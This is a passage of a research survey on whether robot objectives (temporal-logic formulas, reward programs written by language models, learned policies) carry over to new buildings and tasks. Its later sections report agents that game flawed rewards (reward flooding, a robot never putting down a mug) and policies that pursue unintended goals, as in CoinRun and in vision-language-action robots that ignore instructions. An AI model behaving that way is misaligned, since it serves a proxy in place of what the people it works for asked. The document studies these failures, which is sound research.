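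The looser rule accepts a partial match as long as nothing in the skill's labels could violate the formula. If the instruction is to visit the kitchen and the study in either order, a skill for reaching the kitchen might pass through the study on the way. The stricter rule rejects this skill, but the looser one accepts it because the instruction allows visiting the study first. Both rules reject the skill that allows the rug.

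Liu and colleagues tested the method on four 19 × 19 grid maps with nine types of object. After training on 50 formulas, it satisfied over 90% of 500 new ones and never violated a constraint. Most failures under the stricter rule happened because pruning left no path to an accepting state, while under the looser rule the robot usually failed because it ran out of skills to try. Formulas that banned one object until the robot had visited another were the hardest.

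LTL2Action, a method that encodes the formula with a neural network, violated constraints about as often as random actions did. It had trained on the same 50 formulas, which is very few for a network that has to learn to interpret formulas.

LTL-Transfer also ran on a real four-legged robot. The robot learned in simulation to take a book to one desk and juice to another, then carried out eight new combinations of these deliveries. It did not attempt two other tasks because it had no skills that would satisfy their ordering constraints.

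When a task includes a prohibition, refusing it is often better than trying it and risking a violation. But the robot's record of no violations comes from grids where every move succeeds, so a skill that avoids an object in training always avoids it later. On a slippery floor, the robot could slide onto the rug even if the skill's label matched the formula. Each skill is also a policy for one map, so if a builder moves the kitchen door, the robot has to learn its skills again, even though the formula still applies.

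### Policies for formulas that training never included

Another approach is to train one policy for each basic property and combine the policies when an instruction arrives. *Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) can combine policies for "blue" and "square" into one for "blue and square" without more training. A planner then searches a map of regions for a sequence of combined policies that satisfies the formula. If two regions with the same label are equally near, the planner can't predict which one the policy will enter, so it may remove the option of going to that label from there. For example, it could rule out "go to the mug" from a spot equally far from two mugs.

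Comp-LTL took between 0.03 and 0.06 seconds to plan for a new formula. Retraining with reward machines, an earlier method that builds the automaton into the reward, took from 22 minutes to 8.5 hours. But training Comp-LTL's three colour policies took 240 hours in total, so at the average retraining time it saves time only after about 60 formulas. In a test of four formulas, Comp-LTL collected no unwanted objects and the retrained policies collected three. The test is too small to give a success rate.

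Jackermeier and Abate's method, DeepLTL, trains a single network to carry out chains of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid, such as "reach the kitchen, avoid the rug". Given a new formula, DeepLTL searches the formula's automaton for chains that lead to acceptance and follows the one with the highest predicted value. The network receives the whole chain, so if it must visit a blue region and then a green one, it can choose a blue region close to the green one.

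In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) give the network only the current subgoal. They replace the robot's separate sensors for each colour with two inputs, one for whatever it must reach and one for whatever it must avoid. This makes "reach green, avoid blue" and "reach blue, avoid green" the same kind of problem. The method treats avoidance as a hard constraint by learning to predict the worst future violation.

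They compared five methods in a simulator where a robot moves between randomly placed coloured zones. No method had trained on the test formulas, all of which could be satisfied. The two methods not yet described are GCRL-LTL, which chooses its subgoals with a heuristic, and RAD-embeddings, which encodes the whole automaton as numbers.

| Method | Success, shorter formulas | Success, longer formulas | Violations, longer formulas |
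|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| DeepLTL | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| One subgoal at a time | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

DeepLTL probably does worse on longer formulas because it trains on chains up to a certain length, so a longer chain is unfamiliar even if all its subgoals are familiar. Looking only one subgoal ahead also has drawbacks. On the shorter formulas, successful runs of Guo and colleagues' method averaged 255 steps, against 220 for DeepLTL. They also acknowledge that their method may fail at a task that is possible, because completing one subgoal can leave the robot unable to complete the next.

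Constraints that never end are harder to satisfy. Guo and colleagues tested tasks in which the robot had to keep visiting some zones and always avoid another, in runs ten times as long as those in training. In one of these tasks, DeepLTL entered the forbidden zone in 39% of runs and the subgoal method in 7%. A household robot that must never go on the rug would face a similar constraint for far longer.

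The zones move between runs, so these results also show some transfer to new layouts. However, the simulator supplies the correct labelling function every time.

### Finding the landmarks in an unseen city

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, separate the structure of an instruction from the places it mentions. Suppose a drone has to visit the store on Main Street, but only after the bank. Their system, Lang2LTL, works in three stages:

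1. A language model finds the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system compares each phrase with the descriptions in a map database and picks the most similar landmark, here a Walmart and a Chase branch.
3. It replaces the phrases with letters and translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F A ∧ (¬A U B). It then puts the landmarks back.

The translator receives only letters, so it doesn't need retraining for a new city. For each landmark, the database also contains a rule that determines whether the robot is there, and these rules give the planner its labelling function.

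On 2,100 instructions across 21 cities, the first stage was right 98.0% of the time and the second 98.2%. Translation transferred less well. Lang2LTL was tested on two datasets from earlier research without training on either, and got 49.4% of the formulas right on one and 78.3% on the other. A model trained on the second dataset reached 95.5% there. Accuracy also fell when the formula had a structure missing from the training data, which the paper calls "an open challenge". Given maps of two indoor environments, a real robot followed 52 different instructions.

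The high score for finding landmarks depends on every phrase in the test having a correct match, since the researchers took landmarks from the database and had GPT-4 rephrase their names. If an instruction mentions a place that isn't on the map, the system still picks the most similar description, however poor the match.

In the building with no kitchen, "the kitchen" might match the pantry, and the robot would take the mug there without telling anyone. That might satisfy the speaker. But if the building also has no rug, "the rug" might match the blue bath mat, and the robot would treat the mat as forbidden. An engineer could require a minimum similarity for a match, but a threshold high enough to reject the pantry might also reject a kitchenette.

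### Learning what the symbols look like

A robot with only a camera has no database of landmarks. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train a network, the grounder, to recognise the formula's symbols in images without using labelled images. The robot knows the formula and receives a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes that impossible, and 0 otherwise.

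The automaton lets the learner infer what the images show from these rewards. For example, if the formula is ¬r U k and a run ends with −1, the last image must show the robot on the rug, because only r leads to Failed. During training, the grounder gives each symbol a probability, and a probabilistic version of the automaton uses these to predict the reward. The learner then adjusts the grounder to bring the predictions closer to the actual rewards.

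Pannacci and colleagues trained on 10,000 formulas in two simulated worlds with random layouts and compared the results with those of a robot that had the true labels. A score of 1 means the robot always succeeded, and −1 means it always violated the formula.

| World and task | Learned grounding | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, avoid one object | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Grid, avoid one object, longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 |
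| Open plane, visit zones in order | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Open plane, avoid one zone | −0.008 | 0.002 |

The failure in the last row came from the policy rather than the grounder. The grounder was over 95% accurate there, and the robot did no better with the true labels.

Several groundings can explain the same rewards, a problem known as reasoning shortcuts. If every training formula that bans the rug also bans the bath mat, swapping the two labels changes none of the rewards. A later instruction to keep off only the rug could then make the robot avoid the mat and drive over the rug. Training on many formulas helps because some will treat the two objects differently.

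These experiments test new formulas and layouts, but the objects look the same as in training and the dynamics don't change. A grounder trained only on a blue rug could therefore pass by detecting blue instead of rugs. The simulator also used the true labels to decide whether and when each run had succeeded or failed. In a home, a person would have to make those judgements, and the grounder needed up to a million frames of experience in the grid world.

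### No rug, no kitchen and a false alarm

Suppose the new flat has a grey rug that the robot's detector doesn't recognise. The proposition r is then false everywhere, so every run satisfies G ¬r. The planner chooses the six-step route over the rug, the automaton moves to Delivered, and the robot records a success. Its log looks the same as in a flat with no rug. Formal verification wouldn't find the error either, because it would use the same labels.

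A detector that recognises the rug in 10% of images would have only a 27% chance of detecting it during the three steps of the crossing, when the robot is already on it. Before moving, the robot could check whether each proposition in the formula holds anywhere on its map and ask the speaker about any that doesn't. This would reveal the unrecognised rug, but the robot would also ask an unnecessary question in every flat without one.

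In the building with no kitchen, every run fails F k ∧ G ¬r, so under this formula parking on the rug is no worse than anything else the robot could do, and the ban on the rug has no effect. Keeping the ban as a separate constraint solves this part of the problem.

The robot also can't discover from a finite search that F k is impossible. The automaton stays in Carrying, just as it would if the kitchen were behind the next door. Guo and colleagues give each subgoal a time limit, which is the longest time a subgoal took in training plus a margin. When the time runs out, the robot tries another subgoal if the formula allows one, as F(mug in kitchen ∨ mug in pantry) does, while still obeying the constraints. But if the longest time in training was 40 steps and the margin is 50%, the robot gives up after 60 steps, even in a larger building whose kitchen is 70 steps away.

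False alarms cause the opposite error to a missed rug. Suppose the detector reports a rug that isn't there in 2% of steps, independently each time. One report is enough to move the automaton to Failed permanently, so the probability of a false violation within n steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Steps | Probability of a false violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

To keep this probability below 5% over 50 steps, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% per step. False alarms affect the weighted reward much less. With a γ of 0.95, the 2% rate subtracts at most 0.4 from the average return of any route, too little to reverse the robot's preference for the edge route (5.99, compared with 4.78).

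The same error rate for "mug in kitchen" would cause false successes. The automaton would have a 17% chance of moving to Delivered during the nine steps before the robot arrives by the edge route. The robot might then put the mug down in the hall.

These figures assume errors are independent, which they often aren't. In the open-plane experiment, the robot visited zones in order almost perfectly even though its grounder wasn't fully accurate. Independent errors in 5% of steps would have affected 92% of 50-step runs. Pannacci and colleagues explain that it was hard to tell whether the robot was close enough to a zone to count as inside it. An error at the boundary may only delay recognition by a step or two, which does little harm when the task is to reach the zone. A shadow that looks like a rug is worse, because it could trigger an alarm every time the robot passes.

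A simple safeguard is to count a violation only after two reports in a row. If the errors are independent, this reduces the probability of a false violation within 50 steps from 64% to about 2%. But the automaton would not record a robot crossing a corner of the rug in a single step, and a shadow that lasts for several steps could still cause a false violation.

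## Objectives written as programs

Waiting for two rug reports in a row takes one extra line in a program. So does a rule about every mug in the flat, however many there turn out to be. Reward programs, which compute a reward or a verdict from the state, offer four things that weights and ordinary temporal-logic formulas lack or handle clumsily:

- Variables store intermediate results, such as how many steps the robot has spent on the rug.
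- Quantifiers apply a condition to every object of a type ("every mug") or look for at least one ("some mug").
- Counting handles conditions such as "at least two mugs in the kitchen". A formula would need a separate clause for each pair of mugs, which means 10 clauses for five mugs and 45 for ten.
- Calls to perception run a detector, so `mugs()` returns whatever mugs the robot has found in its current flat.

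Calls to perception make the same code usable in many buildings, although the code also inherits the detector's mistakes.

### Three programs for one mug

Suppose positions in the first flat run from west to east, and a wall at 7 metres separates the kitchen from everything else. Leaving out the rug, at least three programs fit the delivery:

```
x(first_mug()) > 7
room_of(first_mug()) == "kitchen"
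all(room_of(m) == "kitchen" for m in mugs())
```

Here `first_mug()` returns the first mug on the detector's list. With one mug and one kitchen, the three programs give the same verdict in every state, so no demonstration in this flat can favour one of them. They differ once something changes:

| Change | Mug past 7 metres | Mug in kitchen | Every mug in kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door moves along the same wall | Delivers the mug by a new route | Delivers the mug by a new route | Delivers the mug by a new route |
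| The kitchen swaps places with a bedroom to the west | Takes the mug to the bedroom | Takes the mug to the kitchen | Takes the mug to the kitchen |
| A second mug appears on the study desk | Delivers the first mug on the list | Delivers the first mug on the list | Delivers both mugs |

All three programs would pass a test that changed only the door, so that test can't distinguish them. The second program takes the mug to the kitchen's new location only if `room_of` reflects the move. If that function reads an outdated floor plan, the robot takes the mug to the bedroom, as it would under the coordinate rule.

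The third program also fails if the detector misses the only mug. The list of mugs is then empty, and in most programming languages a condition on every item of an empty list is true, so the robot reports success without moving. The other two programs stop with an error because there is no first mug, which is more useful.

### When the shortest program wins

A robot that learns programs needs some way to choose among those that fit, and a common choice is to prefer short ones. Suppose the three programs take 6, 8 and 11 bits in the robot's encoding, and each has a prior of 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves the probability. Training in the first flat leaves the ratios as they were. The instruction then changes them:

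| Program | Length | Posterior after training | Likelihood of the instruction | Posterior after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug past 7 metres | 6 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mug in kitchen | 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Every mug in kitchen | 11 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

After training, the coordinate rule is four times as probable as the kitchen rule, only because it is shorter. To reverse that order, the instruction's wording must be more than four times as likely under the kitchen rule as under the coordinate rule. Here it is 16 times as likely, because a speaker who only wanted the mug past some line would rarely mention a kitchen.

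A clearer instruction can make the third program the most probable. If the speaker says "put all the mugs in the kitchen", and the likelihoods under the three programs are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.80, the third program's posterior rises to 0.63. A demonstration from another flat can also help. If the kitchen there is at the west end and the person takes the mug to it, this eliminates the coordinate rule and gives the kitchen rule a probability of 0.89 before anybody speaks.

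A program's length depends on the encoding the designer chooses. If the code for `room_of` were 3 bits shorter, the lengths would be 6, 5 and 8, and the kitchen rule would be the most probable after training, at 0.62. A preference for short programs therefore favours whatever the designer made easy to write. This helps if the designer expected instructions about rooms, but does harm if the robot's programming language is built around coordinates.

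### Games that people invented for a bedroom

Goals other than household instructions also seem to need programs. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) criticise the habit of turning every goal directly into a reward function, whether people specify the goal to a machine or an agent sets its own. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) then tested how well programs can represent goals that people make up.

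They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each one to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. This produced 98 usable games, which the researchers translated by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a section that describes how to play and a section that gives the scoring. It can also say how to set up the room and when the game ends. A throw into a bin looks roughly like this:

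```
(exists (?ball - ball ?bin - hexagonal_bin)
  (then
    (once (agent_holds ?ball))
    (hold (and (in_motion ?ball) (not (agent_holds ?ball))))
    (once (and (in ?bin ?ball) (not (in_motion ?ball))))))
```

The player holds a ball, the ball then moves without anyone holding it, and it comes to rest in the bin. The program specifies types of objects rather than individual objects, so it applies to any ball and any hexagonal bin, wherever they are.

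The full grammar, which Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) published with a preprint of the same title, also has several ways of counting. One gives a point each time the player succeeds, and another gives a point for each different object. The second would suit a flat with two mugs, because the robot would get partial credit for delivering one, which "every mug" doesn't allow.

In this language, "mug" is a type, but "rug" names a single object, like "door" and "north_wall". A program about the rug therefore assumes a room with exactly one rug. The language has a test for the colour of the rug under an object, but no word for a kitchen. These choices suited the bedroom, but someone would have to revise them for a flat.

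To generate new games, Davidson and colleagues first trained a score for how human-like a program is. The score is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size and whether anyone had been observed doing what it requires. They fitted the weights by contrasting the 98 real games with 100,352 corrupted copies, each with a random part replaced. An evolutionary search then mutated and recombined programs, keeping the best one found in each of 2,000 categories. The human games fell into only 47 of them.

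A second group of 100 people rated a sample of games without knowing where they came from. Generated games in the same categories as human games got ratings that did not differ significantly from those of the human games. Raters found generated games from the other categories less human-like, less fun and harder to understand. One of these games gave 40 points for each dodgeball in a bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the bin. Agreement between raters was fairly low, which weakens the evidence that generated games in the shared categories are comparable to human games.

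These results support programs as a way to write down what people want, but they provide little evidence about reuse in another room. Participants saw one of three versions of the bedroom, with the same structure and different toys. Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on 382 recordings of people playing in the bedroom, but they did not move a game to a different room and ask its inventor whether the program still scored it correctly. They describe their model as "inherently coupled" to its environment and data. They also dropped games that were unclear or needed too much interpretation, and those are the instructions most likely to cause problems when reused.

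Some of the findings bear on transfer. After the researchers replaced object names with blanks, the five most common building blocks accounted for 47.5% of all uses, so people evidently reuse the same structures with different objects. But they don't swap objects freely. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, but none stacked balls. One participant who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin because it wouldn't fit inside. If the program above ran in a room whose only ball was a beach ball, no throw could satisfy it, although a person could easily adapt the game.

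In a follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), the same group collected 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball at bins, boxes and portals. A shot varies only in power and angle, so the researchers could score all 36,000 combinations under each goal. They used Bayes' rule to guess which of several goals a player was demonstrating, and their guesses were more accurate than chance with two to eight candidates.

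The candidates always came from the same level, so the experiment doesn't test transfer either. It also gives every goal the same prior. This avoids a bias towards short programs, but goals that agree on every shot remain tied. Each of the five levels has a full version and a version with fewer objects, so an obvious next test would be to run a goal from the full version in the reduced one.

### Rewriting the code or reusing it

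Translating goals into reward code by hand is slow, and since 2023 researchers have used large language models to write it. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes the three systems that started this approach. In Language to Rewards, a language model specifies rewards that a planner uses to control simulated robots. Text2Reward writes detailed rewards from a compact description of the environment and revises them after human feedback. Eureka reads the environment's source code, writes many candidate rewards and improves them over several rounds of training. Its rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

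In a new flat, such a system can run the code it already has or ask the language model for new code. Only running the existing code tests whether the stored objective transfers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists transfer among the benefits of this approach because language models can produce reward functions without human supervision, which describes generating new code. It also notes that the code needs a symbolic description of the environment, which an expert supplies as Python classes. Somebody may have to extend that description for each new building.

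Rewriting the reward code can also change the objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards that a language model wrote from the same description of a grid world, where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The success rates of the resulting policies had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards, compared with 0.3 between training runs on the same reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that the average candidate reward fails, so its method needs several runs to find a good one. A robot that rewrote its reward each time it moved to a new flat could therefore behave differently even if the flats were identical.

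Tests of the same code in a changed environment seem to be rare. The clearest one comes from Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*. Their method, MoVLR, controls a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles:

1. A language model writes a reward as a weighted sum of terms, such as body height, balance and forward speed.
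2. A planner finds movements that maximise it.
3. A vision-language model watches a video of the result, compares it with the best attempt so far and suggests changes.
4. The language model revises the code, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times.

The researchers took the reward written for walking on flat ground and used it elsewhere without changes, while the planner computed new movements. The table gives the distance walked in 10 seconds, compared with a reward that MoVLR had refined in the new setting:

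| New setting | Flat-ground reward, unchanged | Reward refined there |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 2.41 m | 2.76 m |
| Slope | 1.99 m | 2.25 m |
| Weakened leg muscles | 5.12 m | 4.8 m |

On rough ground and on the slope, the unchanged code covers 87% and 88% of the distance. With weakened muscles it does slightly better than the refined code, which suggests that the search doesn't always find the best reward and that small differences here may be noise. In a separate test, a reinforcement learning algorithm learned to pour from a bottle using a reward that MoVLR developed with its planner.

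This is good evidence that generated code can still work after moderate changes to the ground and the body. It doesn't show that the code would handle a case like the second mug, because none of these settings adds an object or makes the instruction ambiguous. Distance also measures only part of "walk forward with an upright posture", and a reward could stop producing the upright posture without any drop in distance.

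Other tests change the task more or less than a household would. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) goes from opening a tap to closing a drawer, pressing a button and operating a coffee machine. Because these are different tasks, success would not show that one instruction had kept its meaning. For comparison, the paper reuses Text2Reward's published code on the tasks the code was written for and generates new code for the rest.

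In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), a language model writes reward programs that predict rewards with 0.99 or 1.00 accuracy on both training and test data. The coordinate rule for the mug would also score 1.00 on any test data from the first flat.

### Code inferred from demonstrations alone

Without an instruction, no wording favours the kitchen rule over the shorter coordinate rule. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards in this setting. A language model sees states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour and writes reward functions that should score the expert states higher. In an evolutionary search, the model then revises the code using states that the code scores badly. Finally, a policy trains on the best reward function, and its trajectories become new negative examples.

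That last step exposes a reward that the policy can satisfy in an unintended way. If a balcony were also past 7 metres, a policy might leave the mug there, and the next version of the code would have to exclude the balcony. In the first flat, however, everything past 7 metres is kitchen, so the step would expose no problem.

Sapora and colleagues score candidate rewards with AIRL's loss, which they say ensures transferable rewards. The loss alone can't ensure this, because the state includes the mug's coordinate. Their reward functions read only the state, as AIRL's theory recommends, but they can still depend on that coordinate. Variety in the training environments could help. BabyAI, one of their three test domains, generates its mazes at random, so a reward tied to a fixed coordinate would soon fail there. They report that the code generalises well to held-out data.

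Their results on simulated bodies cover only the training environment. On the ant, policies trained on code from GPT-4o scored 5,707, compared with 6,239 for the true reward and 4,308 for AIRL. On a humanoid, AIRL scored higher, at 6,512 against 5,809. The search needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per task.

### Goals for a planner

A language model can also write a goal for a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a state meeting some condition. The usual language for this is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), on which Davidson and colleagues based theirs. The mug instruction could become either of these:

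```
(in mug1 kitchen1)
(forall (?m - mug) (exists (?k - kitchen) (in ?m ?k)))
```

If the objects in the new flat have names like `mug_a` and `room_3`, the planner rejects the first goal. It is worse if a different mug there is named `mug1`, because the planner then finds a valid plan for the wrong object. The second goal works with any names, but it means "every mug", which the speaker may not have intended. Neither goal mentions the rug. PDDL can express restrictions on the route, but the language model has to include them.

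### Names, units and missing conditions

Language models often get variable names wrong in reward code, even before the environment or task changes. In *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains a robot hand that works by touch, the models often wrote reward code that failed. Giving them a list of all available variables with their types greatly reduced the failures. Wang and colleagues also found that misreading the interface was one of the two main faults in code written in a single attempt. A robot with different sensors would need a new list, and old code might refer to variables that no longer exist.

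Unlike a missing variable, a number in the wrong units doesn't stop the program. Suppose the code counts a mug as delivered when it is within 5 centimetres of the counter, and checks `distance < 5`. On a robot that reports metres, the check passes for any mug within 5 metres, so the robot may count the mug as delivered before moving it. Wang and colleagues run each new function on dummy inputs, which catches crashes but would not catch this error.

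Thresholds can also depend on the place or the body. Soedarmadji and colleagues note that the height term in their rewards is often just the vertical position of the body's centre of mass. If a reward specifies a fixed height, a walker that walks 2 metres up a one-in-ten slope will be about 20 centimetres too high, even if its posture hasn't changed. This error might explain part of the shortfall on the slope. Height above the ground would be a better measure, but the two are equal on flat ground, so nothing there would lead the language model to use it.

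Missing conditions are harder to notice because the code runs and the numbers look sensible. For example, all three mug programs return true while the robot stands in the kitchen with the mug still in its gripper, the same error that LC-RL often made. The other main fault in Wang and colleagues' audit is what they call reward flooding, where the agent collects bonuses for partial progress and never finishes the task. A condition that allows each bonus only once would often prevent this.

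A bonus that is harmless in one building can keep the robot from finishing its task in another. Suppose the code adds 0.2 for every step that the robot carries the mug, and the run ends on delivery. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, carrying the mug forever is worth 4, while delivering it by the edge route is worth 7.6. If an engineer raises γ to 0.99 for a larger building, carrying the mug forever is worth 20 and delivering it by the same route is worth 11, so the robot never puts it down.

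Bonuses written by a language model can lower an agent's success even in the original task. In a grid world where the agent has to get past lava, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no bonuses and 38.2% with bonuses the model wrote in one attempt, though results varied a lot between runs. Letting the model revise its code after short training runs raised success to 54.4%, still below the agents with no bonuses. On a harder task with a key and a corridor, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%. But the model had advice about typical faults when it revised, and when the first attempt got the same advice, revision had no clear advantage, so much of the gain probably came from the advice.

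*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends limiting what the language model can affect. In Text2Reward and Eureka, the model writes the whole reward, so a bad output can change which policy is optimal. If the model writes only the potential for shaping a separate goal reward, a bad output can slow learning but does not change the optimal policy. This would prevent the carrying problem, provided the shaping term uses the new γ. It would not correct an error in the goal itself, so "past 7 metres" would remain the goal.

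Such errors are easier to find in code than in a neural network because a person can read the line containing the 7. This requires readable code, and *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) criticizes Eureka's rewards for lacking interpretability. Running the program on made-up scenes is a more reliable check. *iARCS* (2026), a system that generates 3D rooms, requires its language model to write a success threshold for each reward function, along with a few small test scenes and their expected rewards.

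For the mug, an engineer could quickly write two test scenes. In one, the kitchen is at the west end and the mug is in it, and the coordinate rule wrongly returns false. In the other, one mug is in the kitchen and another is on the study desk. The program that checks every mug returns false, and the kitchen rule returns true or false depending on which mug is listed first. The engineer has to know what the speaker meant to decide which result is correct. A language model that writes both the program and its tests would probably make the same guess about the meaning in both, so the program would pass even if the guess was wrong.

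## Policies that pursue a different goal from the one given

Even if a reward program passes every test, a policy trained on it can learn a different goal. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network in thousands of simulated flats, with a reward of 1 when a mug reaches the kitchen. If the kitchen is always at the east end, a network that has learned to carry the mug east earns the full reward in every training flat. In a flat with the kitchen at the west end, it takes the mug to a bedroom.

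A planner that uses the rule "mug past 7 metres" would also leave the mug in the bedroom, but it would do so because its stored objective is wrong and the bedroom satisfies it. The network's training reward was correct, and leaving the mug there earns 0. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. Unwanted behaviour scores highly on a badly specified reward, whereas in goal misgeneralization it scores poorly on the reward used in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen together. For example, an engineer could write the 7-metre rule and end up with a network that goes to the end of the longest corridor.

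### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of policies that pursue a different goal from the one given. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In the standard training set, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

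The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out what it was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. So the agent moved as if its goal was to go right, while the critic's predictions fit a goal of reaching the wall, and neither was the intended goal of getting the coin.

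Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Small variations may not be enough, though. In a maze where the cheese was always placed somewhere within a region around the upper right corner, agents kept relying on its location until that region was quite large.

An agent that runs past everything still hits some coins by accident, so success rates should be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while the baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could arise because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

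In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape always occurred together in training, like "rug" and "blue" in the first flat, so the reward doesn't determine whether choosing the gem is an error.

### Following the wrong partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the requirement that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow the partner.

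At test time, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from penalty to penalty and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of capability, and the agent lost much less reward.

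This case arose in an agent built for other research. Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to produce the failure and note that such examples give little information about how common it is.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

Later evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, with no separate objective in between. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where objects start. In their demonstrations, a robot asked to pick up salad dressing made almost the same movements when they replaced the instruction with a random string of letters. It also reached for the bottle's usual place after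 they had removed the bottle. Success rates above 90% fell to nearly zero when they moved the objects or changed the task.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% success to 59.7% with a different camera view and to 37.2% with a different starting pose for the arm. Rewording the instructions reduced it only to 81.5%. A robot that ignores the instruction would also do well on the rewording test, so this result does not by itself show robust language understanding. When the researchers changed the target in both the instruction and the scoring, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

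Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction altogether. The table shows success rates in percent on LIBERO's four suites of tasks:

| Model and input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
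| π0, without | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5, without | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

The Goal suite is different because all ten of its tasks take place in one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and two of the models score almost exactly that. Fei and colleagues report that removing instructions badly hurts OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on the Long suite, but later evidence contradicts this. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and found that unreadable instructions hurt performance by far the most on Goal. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified π0 told only to "do something" scored 96.2% on Object and 5.4% on Goal.

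A blank instruction is an unusual input, so a robot might fail with it even if it normally follows instructions. Giving the robot a different, feasible instruction in a familiar scene is a better test. Fang and colleagues did this with 50 new tasks and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had learned in that scene:

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
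| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This is a fairly pure case of goal misgeneralization, at least on tasks the robots can physically do, because they competently complete a task that nobody asked for. When the researchers removed the old task's object from some scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, so the object's presence caused part of the failure.

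In *DeRail* (2026), robots told to "remain still" often carried out a recognisable task instead, and in many cases it wasn't the original task. A low success rate on the original task can therefore hide a lot of unwanted activity.

### When words make a difference

These models can follow instructions in some scenes. Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for another task in the same Goal scene, and it completed that task in 97% of episodes (*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, 2026). The difference is that training had covered all ten instructions in that scene, while Fang and colleagues used instructions that training had rarely or never paired with their scenes.

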